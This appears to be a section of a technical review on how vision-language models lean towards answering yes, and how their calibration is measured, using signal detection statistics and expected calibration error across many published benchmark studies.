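*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* also applies the method in Bio-VQA, a test in which models judge whether two photographs show the same individual animal. The test covers 18 open models and five collections of wildlife photographs, with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. On randomly chosen pairs, the average d' was only about 0.4.

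The researchers then made the test misleading by pairing photographs of different animals that looked very similar, and photographs of the same animal that looked very different. For 17 of the 18 models, d' became negative, meaning they answered "same" more often for different animals than for the same one. InternVL3-8B went from 0.68 on random pairs to −0.74 on these. Guessing would give a d' near 0, so a clearly negative value shows that the model was using a misleading cue, in this case overall resemblance, and changing its threshold for answering "same" can't correct that.

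The criterion was negative for 17 of the 18 models, meaning they leaned towards "same". It became more negative as the pairs got harder. As with GeoVerify, some of that change may come from the pairs themselves rather than from a greater willingness to say yes.

### Models that lean towards no

Opus and Qwen3-VL-8B had a positive c at every distance in GeoVerify, and Phi-3.5-Vision showed the same bias toward no on POPE. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports yes-rates of 39% to 43% for Phi-3.5-Vision, depending on the version of the benchmark. On the random version, its accuracy of 87.0% and yes-rate of 39.0% correspond to a hit rate of 76% and a false-acceptance rate of 2%, so almost all its errors were missed objects.

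Even models in the same family can be biased in opposite directions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, asked models about objects in 500 photographs, then asked again after covering each object with a black patch. Qwen2-VL-2B's yes-rate was 2.9 points below the base rate, while the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B's was 15.2 points above it. The smaller model was also better at telling visible objects from covered ones, with a d' of 2.77 against 1.97. Black patches are unusual in photographs, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary absent objects.

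In Zhou's earthquake test, the system's tendency to answer no caused it to miss 27 of 37 unsafe buildings. A correction designed to make a model say yes less often would have made this worse.

A positive c can arise because the model demands strong evidence or because it favors the word "no". Dong and colleagues separated these explanations in text-only models by asking both whether using a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, was a wise choice and whether it was a mistake. Only a model that favors the word "no" will seem reluctant to use the tool when asked the first question and eager when asked the second. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could determine well, 18 leaned towards no on the original wording. They tested 16 models with reversed questions. The preference for the word "no" explained nearly all of the lean in four of them, while the other twelve remained reluctant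 after the researchers corrected for that preference.

Similar reversals can show when a model gives a fixed answer to questions about images. In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) asked eight vision-language models whether two things in a photograph were the same in some respect, and then whether they were different. This reversal always changes the correct answer, but the models repeated their first answer on 31.4% of the questions. As with negated questions, some of those repeats may come from misunderstanding the reversal rather than from a preference for one word.

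## Measuring calibration on yes questions and no questions separately

To check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, a tester needs all of the model's answers, not only the confident false acceptances counted for GeoVerify. Grouping those answers by whether the correct answer is yes or no works well for error rates but can be misleading for calibration.

### Expected calibration error

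The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten groups of equal width, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. If group b contains n_b of the n answers, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three groups.

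| Answers | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| 30 | 75% | 24 | 80% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 55% | 9 | 45% | 10 points | 2.0 points |

The last column adds up to 11 points, so the ECE is 0.11. The model is overconfident in the top and bottom rows and underconfident in the middle one, but the ECE drops the sign of each gap. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, therefore added a net calibration error that keeps the sign. Here that error is −0.08, the overall accuracy of 73% minus the average confidence of 81%. They found GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision overconfident in December 2023, on 39 difficult photographs from Japan.

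Two other measures often appear beside ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), and it adds a heavy penalty for confident errors: a wrong answer costs 0.98 at 99% confidence but only 0.30 at 55%. AUROC, as calibration studies use it, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it adds whether the confidence can help a user find the errors. (The area under the ROC curve in the previous section compared positive questions with negative ones.)

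A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked Qwen2-VL-2B to identify food in photographs from four options. The model got 93% right when the photographs had heavy motion blur. Its stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% under all 19 image conditions, so it was close to the accuracy under blur. But the AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.57, barely above chance, while the token probabilities of the same answers reached 0.96. Both AUROCs rest on only about seven errors. When Ferdous darkened the photographs severely, accuracy fell to 22%, stated confidence stayed at 87%, and ECE rose to 0.65.

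### Do two speakers mean the same landmark?

*Seeing Is Not Sharing*, by Li, Gatt and Poesio, computes ECE separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no. It uses transcripts of 128 conversations in which a giver describes a route to a follower. Each has a map that the other can't see, and the maps differ slightly. In one pair, the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has one, so both can say "the parked van" and mean different vans. The model receives a conversation with one such expression marked and must predict whether both people currently understand it as the same landmark.

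Yes is the correct answer for 72.1% of the 13,077 marked expressions. Most of the 3,642 negative cases are expressions the speakers had not yet settled. Only 239 are misunderstandings, in which the speakers had settled on different landmarks.

The detailed results are for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from 2025. The researchers restricted its answers to yes or no and used the probability of the answer token as its confidence. In the results below, the model's input included the conversation from its beginning to the end of the current leg of the route.

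| Maps provided | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | ECE, positive cases | ECE, negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 86.3% | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.235 |
| Both | 73.7% | 91.2% | 0.174 | 0.094 | 0.403 |
| Giver's only | 75.6% | 92.7% | 0.172 | 0.057 | 0.484 |
| Follower's only | 74.3% | 92.9% | 0.185 | 0.061 | 0.524 |

In every row, the overall ECE nearly equals average confidence minus accuracy, so almost all of the miscalibration is overconfidence. Maps reduced this overconfidence because they raised accuracy more than confidence. But on the negative cases, ECE rose from 0.235 to 0.403 with both maps and to 0.524 with the follower's map alone. Li, Gatt and Poesio conclude that the maps produce "spurious certainty" in the model and do not merely shift its threshold.

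They also checked whether the pictures were responsible. In some runs, they replaced the maps with a written list of the landmarks on each, with or without a description of the differences. In others, they used plain gray images or maps from an unrelated pair. The table gives the hit rate (H), the false-acceptance rate (F), and the d' and c calculated from them.

| Information about the maps | Yes-rate | H | F | d' | c |
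|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 59.0% | 32.3% | 0.69 | +0.12 |
| Landmark names in writing | 67.5% | 75.6% | 46.7% | 0.78 | −0.31 |
| Names and differences in writing | 71.6% | 81.0% | 47.2% | 0.95 | −0.40 |
| Both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 48.2% | 0.97 | −0.44 |
| Giver's map only | 79.1% | 87.9% | 56.4% | 1.01 | −0.67 |
| Follower's map only | 79.4% | 87.2% | 59.2% | 0.90 | −0.68 |
| Gray images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 9.0% | 0.57 | +1.06 |
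| Unrelated maps | 19.3% | 22.2% | 11.6% | 0.43 | +0.98 |

Written descriptions moved the model towards yes nearly as much as the maps did, while gray images and unrelated maps moved it strongly towards no. The shift towards yes therefore comes from the maps' content, not from the mere presence of an image. The unrelated maps are an imperfect control because they often lack the landmark the speakers are discussing, which is a separate reason to answer no.

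The maps affected other models differently. Providing both maps raised the yes-rate of Qwen3-VL-2B from 48.3% to 70.7% and that of Gemma-3-4B from 27.9% to 40.0%, but lowered that of Qwen3-VL-4B from 36.8% to 22.5%. Gemma-3-12B answered no to more than three quarters of the cases with or without maps. With both maps, Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma-3-12B had ECEs of 0.494 and 0.531, far worse than Qwen3-VL-8B. Their yes-rates were so far below the base rate that most of their errors must have been wrong noes. Their confidence averaged above 90% across all answers, so confident errors on this task are not limited to yes answers. The Gemma models also misread more of the landmark names, so some of their noes may reflect trouble reading the maps.

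### A perfectly calibrated model can fail the split

Suppose a model answers yes to 100 questions with 80% confidence each time, and the correct answer is yes for 80 of them. Since 80% of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0. But its ECE is 0.2 on the 80 questions whose correct answer is yes, where it is always right, and 0.8 on the 20 whose correct answer is no, where it is always wrong.

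Nothing is wrong with this model's confidence. Splitting the questions by their correct answer uses information the model doesn't have, and here it sorts the model's answers into right and wrong ones. Any model will look overconfident on a group made up of its own errors, so a higher ECE on questions whose correct answer is no doesn't by itself prove miscalibration.

The last column shows roughly how large a gap we should expect on the map task from a model that tells positive cases from negative ones exactly as well as Qwen3-VL-8B did with both maps (d' = 0.97). We assume that the model's evidence follows two equally wide bell curves, that it calculates P(yes) correctly using the 72.1% base rate, and that it answers yes whenever P(yes) is above 50%.

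| | Qwen3-VL-8B, both maps | Perfectly calibrated model, same d' |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, positive cases | 82% | 93% |
| Accuracy, negative cases | 52% | 31% |
| Average confidence, positive cases | 91% | 78% |
| Average confidence, negative cases | 90–92% | 68% |
| ECE, positive cases | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| ECE, negative cases | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| ECE, all cases | 0.17 | 0 |

On this task, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE on negative cases almost as high as the real model's 0.403, so that figure is less alarming than it looks.

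The rows for average confidence show that Qwen3-VL-8B is still overconfident. The published figures nearly determine its average for each kind of case, because a group's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and the two averages have to combine to 91.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B was more confident than the calibrated model by about 13 points on positive cases and more than 20 points on negative ones. Its ECE on negative cases is similar to the calibrated model's only because it also got more of them right.

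### Grouping by the answer given

A user sees the model's answer but not the correct one, so it helps to know how often a yes or a no given with 90% confidence is right. The tester therefore computes ECE separately for the model's yes answers and no answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0 on both.

This split can also reveal errors that cancel out in the overall figure. Suppose a model gives 50 yes answers and 50 no answers, all with 80% confidence, and 70% of the yes answers and 90% of the no answers are right. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the overall ECE is 0. But the yes answers are overconfident by 10 points, and the no answers are underconfident by the same amount.

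For the map study, the hit rates and false-acceptance rates give the share of each answer that was right.

| Maps provided | Yes answers that are right | No answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 39% |
| Both | 82% | 53% |
| Giver's only | 80% | 58% |
| Follower's only | 79% | 55% |

The no answers were less reliable than the yes answers. With both maps, 53% of the noes were right, compared with 82% of the yeses. The noes made up 27% of all answers, and confidence averaged 91.2% overall. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, the noes must have averaged at least 68% and the yeses at least 88%. Both kinds of answer were therefore overconfident, the noes by at least 15 points and the yeses by at least 6.

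These shares depend on the base rate. If half the cases were positive and the model's hit rate and false-acceptance rate stayed the same, only 63% of its yes answers would be right, compared with 74% of its no answers.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* reports an extreme case in which LLaVA-Med-7B said yes to every question it answered. In one part of the test, all 452 findings were present, so every yes was right. In another, the finding was present in 650 of 1,400 cases, so a yes was right about 46% of the time. No single confidence level could be calibrated for both parts. To measure how far a model's yes can be trusted in practice, testers need a test with a realistic base rate, and they should report that rate next to the ECE.

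Each split also leaves fewer answers in every confidence group, which pushes ECE up. If a group has 20 answers and the model's confidence and true accuracy are both 80%, chance alone produces an average gap of 7 points between confidence and measured accuracy. With a few hundred questions, it is better to use fewer groups, or to compare two models on the same number of answers.

### What the maps changed

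Measuring ECE separately for each correct answer can still be informative when a model answers the same questions under different conditions. All 13,077 cases and their correct answers stayed the same whether or not the model received maps, so a change in ECE on the negative cases must come from the model's behavior. It may come from lower accuracy, higher confidence or both.

Here the rise in ECE on the negative cases came almost entirely from lower accuracy. The model wrongly answered yes more often, with about the same confidence as before. With both maps, ECE on these cases rose by 16.8 points and accuracy fell by 15.9. Average confidence was 89–91% without maps and 90–92% with them. With the follower's map alone, accuracy fell by 27 points and confidence rose by at most 4.

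This pattern is consistent with a shift in the threshold, which the signal detection figures also show. Both maps raised d' from 0.69 to 0.97, so the model became better at telling the cases apart. They also moved c from +0.12 to −0.44, so the model answered yes more readily.

Whether it said yes *too* readily depends on the standard. When a share p of the cases is positive and the curves are equally wide, the criterion that maximizes accuracy is

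c = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / d'.

For a base rate of 72.1% and a d' of 0.97, the accuracy-maximizing criterion is −0.95 / 0.97, or about −0.98. The model with both maps had a criterion of −0.44, so it still answered yes less often than would maximize accuracy. Moving the criterion to −0.98 would raise its accuracy from 73.7% to about 76%, but it would then answer yes to 69% of the negative cases instead of 48%. Without maps, the model answered no so often that its accuracy was 61.4%, well below the 72.1% it would have got by always answering yes.

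Li, Gatt and Poesio are right that map content pushes Qwen3-VL-8B towards yes and makes it worse at noticing when two people have not understood each other. For someone who wants to catch misunderstandings, that is a serious fault regardless of accuracy. Their stronger claim, that the maps create unjustified certainty rather than just moving a threshold, does not follow from the ECE figures. The model was already badly overconfident without maps. The maps may have made the model more confident in its wrong yeses and less confident in its correct noes, which would leave the average unchanged. Average confidence for each combination of the model's answer and the correct answer would show whether this happened.

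The prompt contains a statement that the maps may differ but does not give the base rate. If we assume equal numbers of positive and negative cases, a c of 0 would maximize accuracy, and by that standard −0.44 is a clear bias toward yes.

### Calibration across models and tasks

Broader studies find that overconfidence is common, but they offer little evidence about yes answers in particular. Xuan and colleagues report results by benchmark, and Welch and colleagues report them by dataset. Byun and colleagues report yes/no questions separately from open ones, but they do not divide the yes/no questions by correct answer or by the model's answer.

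*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated confidence of ten models. OpenAI's o3 was the best calibrated on most tests. On MMMU-Pro, a collection of university-level questions about images, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047, compared with 0.321 for GPT-4.1. Some of that difference reflects accuracy, since a model that is nearly always confident looks better calibrated when it is right more often. MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, gives a fairer comparison because all ten models scored between 42.6% and 50.0%. On that test, o3's ECE was 0.242 and GPT-4.1's was 0.485.

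Xuan and colleagues attribute the advantage to training models to reason with images as well as text. The two models trained this way, o3 and o4-mini, both come from OpenAI, so other differences in training could also explain the advantage. In another test, they presented the same content either as an image or as text. Most models were worse calibrated with the image. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text. However, o3 was better calibrated with images, with an ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.081 for text.

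In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 670 yes/no questions and 1,342 open-ended questions about medical images. They asked each question at least 20 times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. The table shows the yes/no results for the smallest and largest model in each family.

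| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 74.0% | 96.4% | 0.235 | 0.586 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 99.1% | 0.219 | 0.521 |
| InternVL3-2B | 69.6% | 85.7% | 0.181 | 0.693 |
| InternVL3-38B | 77.5% | 84.2% | 0.106 | 0.662 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.4% | 73.0% | 0.122 | 0.598 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 61.5% | 80.3% | 0.200 | 0.618 |

All eight models were overconfident, and more so on the open questions. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Changing the prompt did not consistently help, but adjusting the confidence afterwards with labeled examples worked much better.

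Repeating a question can reveal little about whether a model's answer is correct. On the 355 yes/no questions from one of the three datasets, Qwen3-VL-32B gave practically the same answer each time a question was repeated, so its average confidence rounded to 100%. About 20% of its answers were wrong, and the AUROC was 0.5, so its confidence could not help identify the wrong ones.

Token probabilities can be just as extreme. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), all 2,000 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to VQA v2 questions fell into the highest confidence group. Their average confidence was 99.9%, but only 55.6% were right. ECE is then the difference between these two figures, about 0.44. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers combined the token probabilities of short answers.

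When confidence is mostly near 100%, most of the ten equal-width groups contain too few answers for a reliable estimate. Byun and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a version of ECE with equal numbers of answers in each group. The two versions usually give similar values for their models.

### Confidence after step-by-step reasoning

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured how much written reasoning distorts the probability of the final answer. They tested four open models on four datasets, with and without an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning increased the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer's token probability in 13 of the 16 model-dataset pairs. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200, although accuracy hardly changed.

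To find the cause, researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B had written, masked every mention of the answer it was about to give, and recalculated the probability of that answer. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

| Condition | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.50 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Reasoning, answer masked | 0.48 |
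| Reasoning, as many random tokens masked | 0.21 |

The answers were identical in the last three rows, so calibration worsened mostly because the answer appeared in the reasoning. A tester who wants token probabilities for a yes/no question should therefore read them from a direct answer, before the model generates reasoning that supports one side.

Agreement between repeated replies remained a much more reliable measure of confidence. Welch and colleagues sampled ten replies per question and used the share that agreed with the majority as the confidence score. Reasoning improved the ECE of this measure in all 16 combinations. But agreement can't correct for a preference that affects all ten replies. If a model leans towards yes in every line of reasoning, the replies will agree and the confidence will be high.

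Stated confidence has a different weakness, which is that it often barely changes when the model expresses doubt. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence that Qwen3-VL-4B would state just before and just after phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in its reasoning. Confidence changed by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of cases, and it showed no general tendency to fall. It need not always drop, since a hesitation can lead to a successful correction, but it would be surprising if doubt almost never mattered.

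Training for better calibration does not necessarily solve this. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes one such training method, and a manual review of its models' answers found that invented or misperceived visual details were the main source of overconfident errors. Yang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way and measured an ECE of only 0.081, but the model's average confidence rose when they hid its reasoning from it.

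## Finding out why a model prefers yes

A negative criterion shows that a model leans towards yes, but not why. The model may have learned from examples in which yes was nearly always right. It may expect a refrigerator in any kitchen because kitchens in its training text usually have one. It may detect that the refrigerator is missing but lose that information before it answers, or give most of its attention to parts of the prompt unrelated to the picture. Researchers have tested all of these explanations, mostly on small open models whose internals they can examine. The tests assume a sound readout, since a faulty one can make a model appear to prefer yes when it doesn't.

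### Training data in which yes is usually right

The usual explanation is unbalanced training data. Models learn to respond to users from collections of questions and answers called instruction sets. In early sets, most questions were about things that were in the picture, so a model could do well in training by agreeing with the question. LRV-Instruction, a 2023 dataset, was an early attempt to correct the imbalance by including questions about things that were absent or wrongly described.

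Unbalanced training data is a plausible cause of yes-bias, because the skewed questions in the first VQA dataset affected earlier systems, but few researchers have tested this directly. Chan and colleagues found little in earlier work on the causes of yes-bias beyond tentative references to unbalanced data. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of one model on datasets that differ only in their share of no answers, then compare the copies' criteria for answering yes.

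*Represented but misread* describes a similar experiment with text-only models. Jochen Laubrock added 2,000 news texts, correctly labeled as written by a person or an AI, to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model then got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgments of chat messages inverted, so it was more inclined to call a message AI-written if a person had written it than if an AI had. A small set of examples can therefore change how a model answers, even on material unlike the examples. The experiment did not vary the balance between yes and no.

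*VaPR* reports that preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses, moved several models from favoring yes on NaturalBench to favoring no. The paper attributes this to better perception and reasoning. But yes is the correct answer to half of NaturalBench's yes/no questions, so better perception alone should bring the yes-rate to about 50%, not below it. The training probably also raised the models' threshold for answering yes.

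### Covering an object in a training photograph

In 2025, Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on POPE, tested the related idea that a model learns which objects belong in a scene and then reports them even when they are absent. Their benchmark, POPEv2, is the test mentioned earlier in which a black rectangle covers an object. Its 500 photographs come from the MSCOCO training set, which many developers have used to train their models. Each covered object filled 5% to 25% of the picture, and people confirmed that it was no longer visible.

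The table gives the hit rate on the originals and the true negative rate on the covered versions, with d' and c calculated from them.

| Model | Hit rate | True negative rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% | 1.66 | −0.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% | 51.0% | 1.61 | −0.78 |
| LLaVA-1.5-MoF-13B (two image encoders) | 89.8% | 52.8% | 1.34 | −0.60 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% | 1.88 | −0.52 |
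| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94.4% | 65.8% | 2.00 | −0.59 |
| InternVL2-4B | 89.4% | 64.4% | 1.62 | −0.44 |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 64.2% | 1.39 | −0.33 |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0% | 65.2% | 1.52 | −0.37 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% | 2.77 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% | 2.54 | −0.50 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% | 1.97 | −0.62 |

Ten of the eleven models lean towards yes. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for 51% of the covered objects, far more than the 11% to 26% of absent objects in the three studies of POPE's adversarial questions compared earlier. A covered object is highly plausible because it was part of the scene. But the rectangle is ambiguous evidence because it has the size and position of the missing object. A person who saw a black box on a dog's bed might reasonably guess that a dog was behind it.

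To test whether training on these photographs mattered, Li and colleagues built the same kind of test from MSCOCO's validation images, which they treat as unseen. LLaVA-1.5 got a higher F1 score on those. They also had the model write new captions for images from its own training data. The original captions contained almost no invented objects but the new ones contained many, so the model was not repeating false statements from its training captions. More likely, it had learned from accurate captions which objects go together and applied the pattern too freely. Neither experiment tested the separate possibility that the model had seen too many yes answers.

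Image resolution may also matter. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which processes images at higher resolution than LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered yes for 34% of the covered objects, compared with 51% for the older model. LLaVA-NeXT-7B also had better training data, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

### Information that does not reach the answer

A model can hold the right information internally and still give the wrong answer. To look for such cases, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the model's internal numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B to detect dogs, using 7,000 ordinary images, half of them with a dog. They tested the probes on 177 photographs in which they had covered the dog. The best probe on image information was right 100% of the time, and the one that used the image positions in the last layer was right 94.9% of the time.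 The model itself answered correctly only 80.8% of the time.

The researchers conclude that the bias lies mainly in the output layer, which turns the model's last internal state into a logit for each token. The evidence for that location is weaker than the evidence for the gap. All 177 photographs have the same correct answer, so a probe that leaned towards "no dog" would score well without containing more information. Comparing the areas under the ROC curves of the probe and the model's logit gap, on covered and uncovered dogs, would remove that problem. The probes also averaged over many positions, but the output layer receives only the state at the last one, so information could be lost before it reaches the output layer. Dogs were also an easy case, since the model wrongly accepted 19% of covered dogs but 51% of covered objects in general.

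Li and colleagues also retrained only the output layer, which raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's true negative rate from 49.0% to 84.2%. But the hit rate, calculated from their other figures, fell from 95.4% to 82.0%. The criterion moved from −0.85 to +0.04, while d' rose only from 1.66 to 1.92. A new threshold at the output can offset a bias toward yes that arises anywhere in the model, so correcting the bias there does not show where it began.

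*Represented but misread* offers a stronger method for locating such a fault. Laubrock compared six open text-only base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their post-trained versions, which developers have turned into assistants. Probes distinguished AI-written from human-written texts well, but the models' answers did not, and they often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering d' by 0.34 on average. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, probes were nearly perfect in every model, but several base models still answered badly until post-training fixed their answers. Post-training can therefore improve or worsen how a model turns evidence it already represents into an answer.

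To find where this happened, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other. In the two models with saved versions from each stage of post-training, the damage to the authorship judgments arose during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example dialogues, and came from weights in the early layers, not the output layer. Swapping layers gives better evidence of location than a gap between probe and answer, because it tests whether the behavior changes when the suspected weights are replaced. The same swap between versions of a vision-language model from before and after instruction training could show whether that training creates the preference for yes, and in which layers.

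Post-training also changed how the models responded to hints about the likely answer. If a prompt raises the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, the log-odds of "AI" should rise by ln(4) − ln(1/4), or 2.77. The base models' log-odds moved less than they should have, and those of most post-trained models moved more. A prompt that hints yes is likely could therefore push a post-trained model too far towards yes.

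### What the model answers without the picture

If habits learned from text push a model towards yes, they should still do so when there is no picture. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, looked for this in the full POPE test, which uses photographs from three collections. With the pictures, LLaVA-1.5 had these yes-rates, against a base rate of 50% throughout:

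| Source of photographs | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 49.6% | 53.0% | 59.8% |
| A-OKVQA | 59.2% | 65.0% | 75.8% |
| GQA | 60.2% | 71.3% | 76.6% |

On the random questions, LLaVA-1.5 distinguished present from absent objects about equally well in all three collections. Its d', calculated from the published rates, was 2.49 for MSCOCO, 2.36 for A-OKVQA and 2.44 for GQA. But it leaned towards yes on A-OKVQA (c = −0.45) and GQA (c = −0.53), and not on MSCOCO (c = +0.02). All three used the same question template, so the wording of the template cannot explain the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that A-OKVQA and GQA are less like the model's training data. The model would also appear to lean towards yes if the labels for those two collections missed more objects.

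They then ran the GQA questions without pictures and report that the yes-rate was already high. They conclude that the language model's preference for yes carries over to the full system. On the random version, LLaVA-1.5, with its answers sampled at random from the likelier tokens, answered yes to 1,207 questions both with and without the picture. If that version had its usual 3,000 questions, the yes-rate without pictures was at least 40%.

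An overlap of 40% could occur by chance. If the yes-rate was 60% with pictures and 67% without, and the two answers were unrelated, about 40% of the questions would still get two yeses. A better test is to take only the negative questions and split them by the model's answer without the picture. If the false-acceptance rate with the picture is clearly higher in the group that got a yes without it, the model's tendency to say yes without the picture probably influences its answers with it.

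Asking the question without the picture can detect a general tendency to answer yes, or a tendency to answer yes about common objects, but not the expectations behind POPE's adversarial errors. Those depend on the scene, and without a photograph of a kitchen, nothing suggests a refrigerator in particular. A tester could instead describe the kitchen in words without mentioning a refrigerator, then ask whether there is one. A blank picture is a poor substitute, because gray images pushed Qwen3-VL-8B strongly towards no in the study of map conversations.

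Liu and colleagues also observed that LLaVA-1.5 was more confident in its yes answers than in its no answers. This is weak evidence of a preference for yes, because the model in Jayakumar and Thilak's audit showed a similar pattern but answered yes less than half the time. The gap between its yes and no logits averaged 2.07 when it correctly answered yes and 1.48 when it correctly answered no.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, keep the scene in the text and measure the strength of the habit for each example. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." In the photograph, the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. Without the photograph, a model may choose "volleyball". The researchers score the habit as

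P(text-only choice) / (P(text-only choice) + P(correct word)),

with both probabilities taken from the text alone. If "volleyball" has 60% and "soccer" 15%, the score is 0.8. Across 2,839 examples, a higher score went with fewer correct completions in all five models, which came from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 families.

The researchers also asked four of the models yes/no questions about examples where the text-only choice was wrong. They compared cases where the model kept its wrong word after receiving the picture with cases where it switched to the correct one.

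| Type of question | Correct answer | Correct when the model kept the wrong word | Correct when the picture corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the women playing soccer? | yes | 74–89% | 89–98% |
| Are the women playing volleyball? | no | 16–30% | 53–61% |

Models that had kept the wrong word usually confirmed the true statement, but they also confirmed the false one. This result is partly circular, because a model that has just completed the sentence with "volleyball" is likely to agree that the women are playing it. The percentages also cover only 37 to 56 such cases per model. In the last column, which avoids the circularity, the models still failed at least 39% of the checks whose correct answer was no.

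A wrong yes can also come from the wording of the prompt, since a question like "Is there a refrigerator?" mentions the object it asks about. In *VTK-Bench*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separate the influence of text from that of prior knowledge by asking questions for which the picture, the accompanying text and common knowledge each support a different answer. For example, a picture might show a drone with eight propellers while the text claims six and most drones have four. The model's answer shows which source it followed. In most of the 11 open models they tested, prior knowledge caused more errors than misleading text. Larger Qwen3-VL models followed misleading text much less often, but their reliance on prior knowledge did not fall steadily with size. These were not yes/no questions, so the results don't measure a preference for the word "yes".

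### Attention to the tokens before the image

At every layer, each position in a model's input takes in information from itself and earlier positions. Attention weights, which add up to 100%, set how much comes from each. Chan and colleagues divide LLaVA-1.5-7B's input into the tokens before the image (including a start marker and a general system message), the image, and the user's question. Earlier studies they cite found that the tokens before the image often receive more than 70% of the attention. Some of these tokens are attention sinks, which receive large weights although they carry little meaning.

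The researchers intervened in the last eight of the model's 32 layers. They set the attention weights of the tokens before the image to zero, then divided the freed attention between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had. For example, if the tokens before the image start with 70% of the attention, the image with 20% and the question with 10%, the image ends up with 66.7% and the question with 33.3%. The table shows the results on six tests, with d' and c again calculated from the published figures.

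| Test (base rate) | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Paired accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench (42.2%) | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 9.8% → 19.1% | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
| Winoground (50%) | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 7.4% → 19.5% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| SugarCrepe (50%) | 92.0% → 85.7% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 15.2% → 25.9% | 1.60 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
| NaturalBench (50%) | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 21.6% → 34.6% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
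| BEAF (34.1%) | 44.7% → 32.6% | 83.7% → 88.4% | 78.6% → 84.7% | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → +0.28 |
| MME (50%) | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 30.8% → 21.5% | 1.67 → 1.59 | +0.28 → +0.75 |

The yes-rate fell on every test, and accuracy rose on all but MME. Paired accuracy on Winoground more than doubled to 19.5%, but this is still below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The last two columns show that the criterion rose on all six tests, by 0.4 to 1.1, while sensitivity changed by about 0.1 or less on five of them and fell on Winoground. The intervention therefore seems to work mostly by raising the amount of evidence needed for a yes. This helps where the model was biased towards yes and does harm on MME, where it was already biased towards no.

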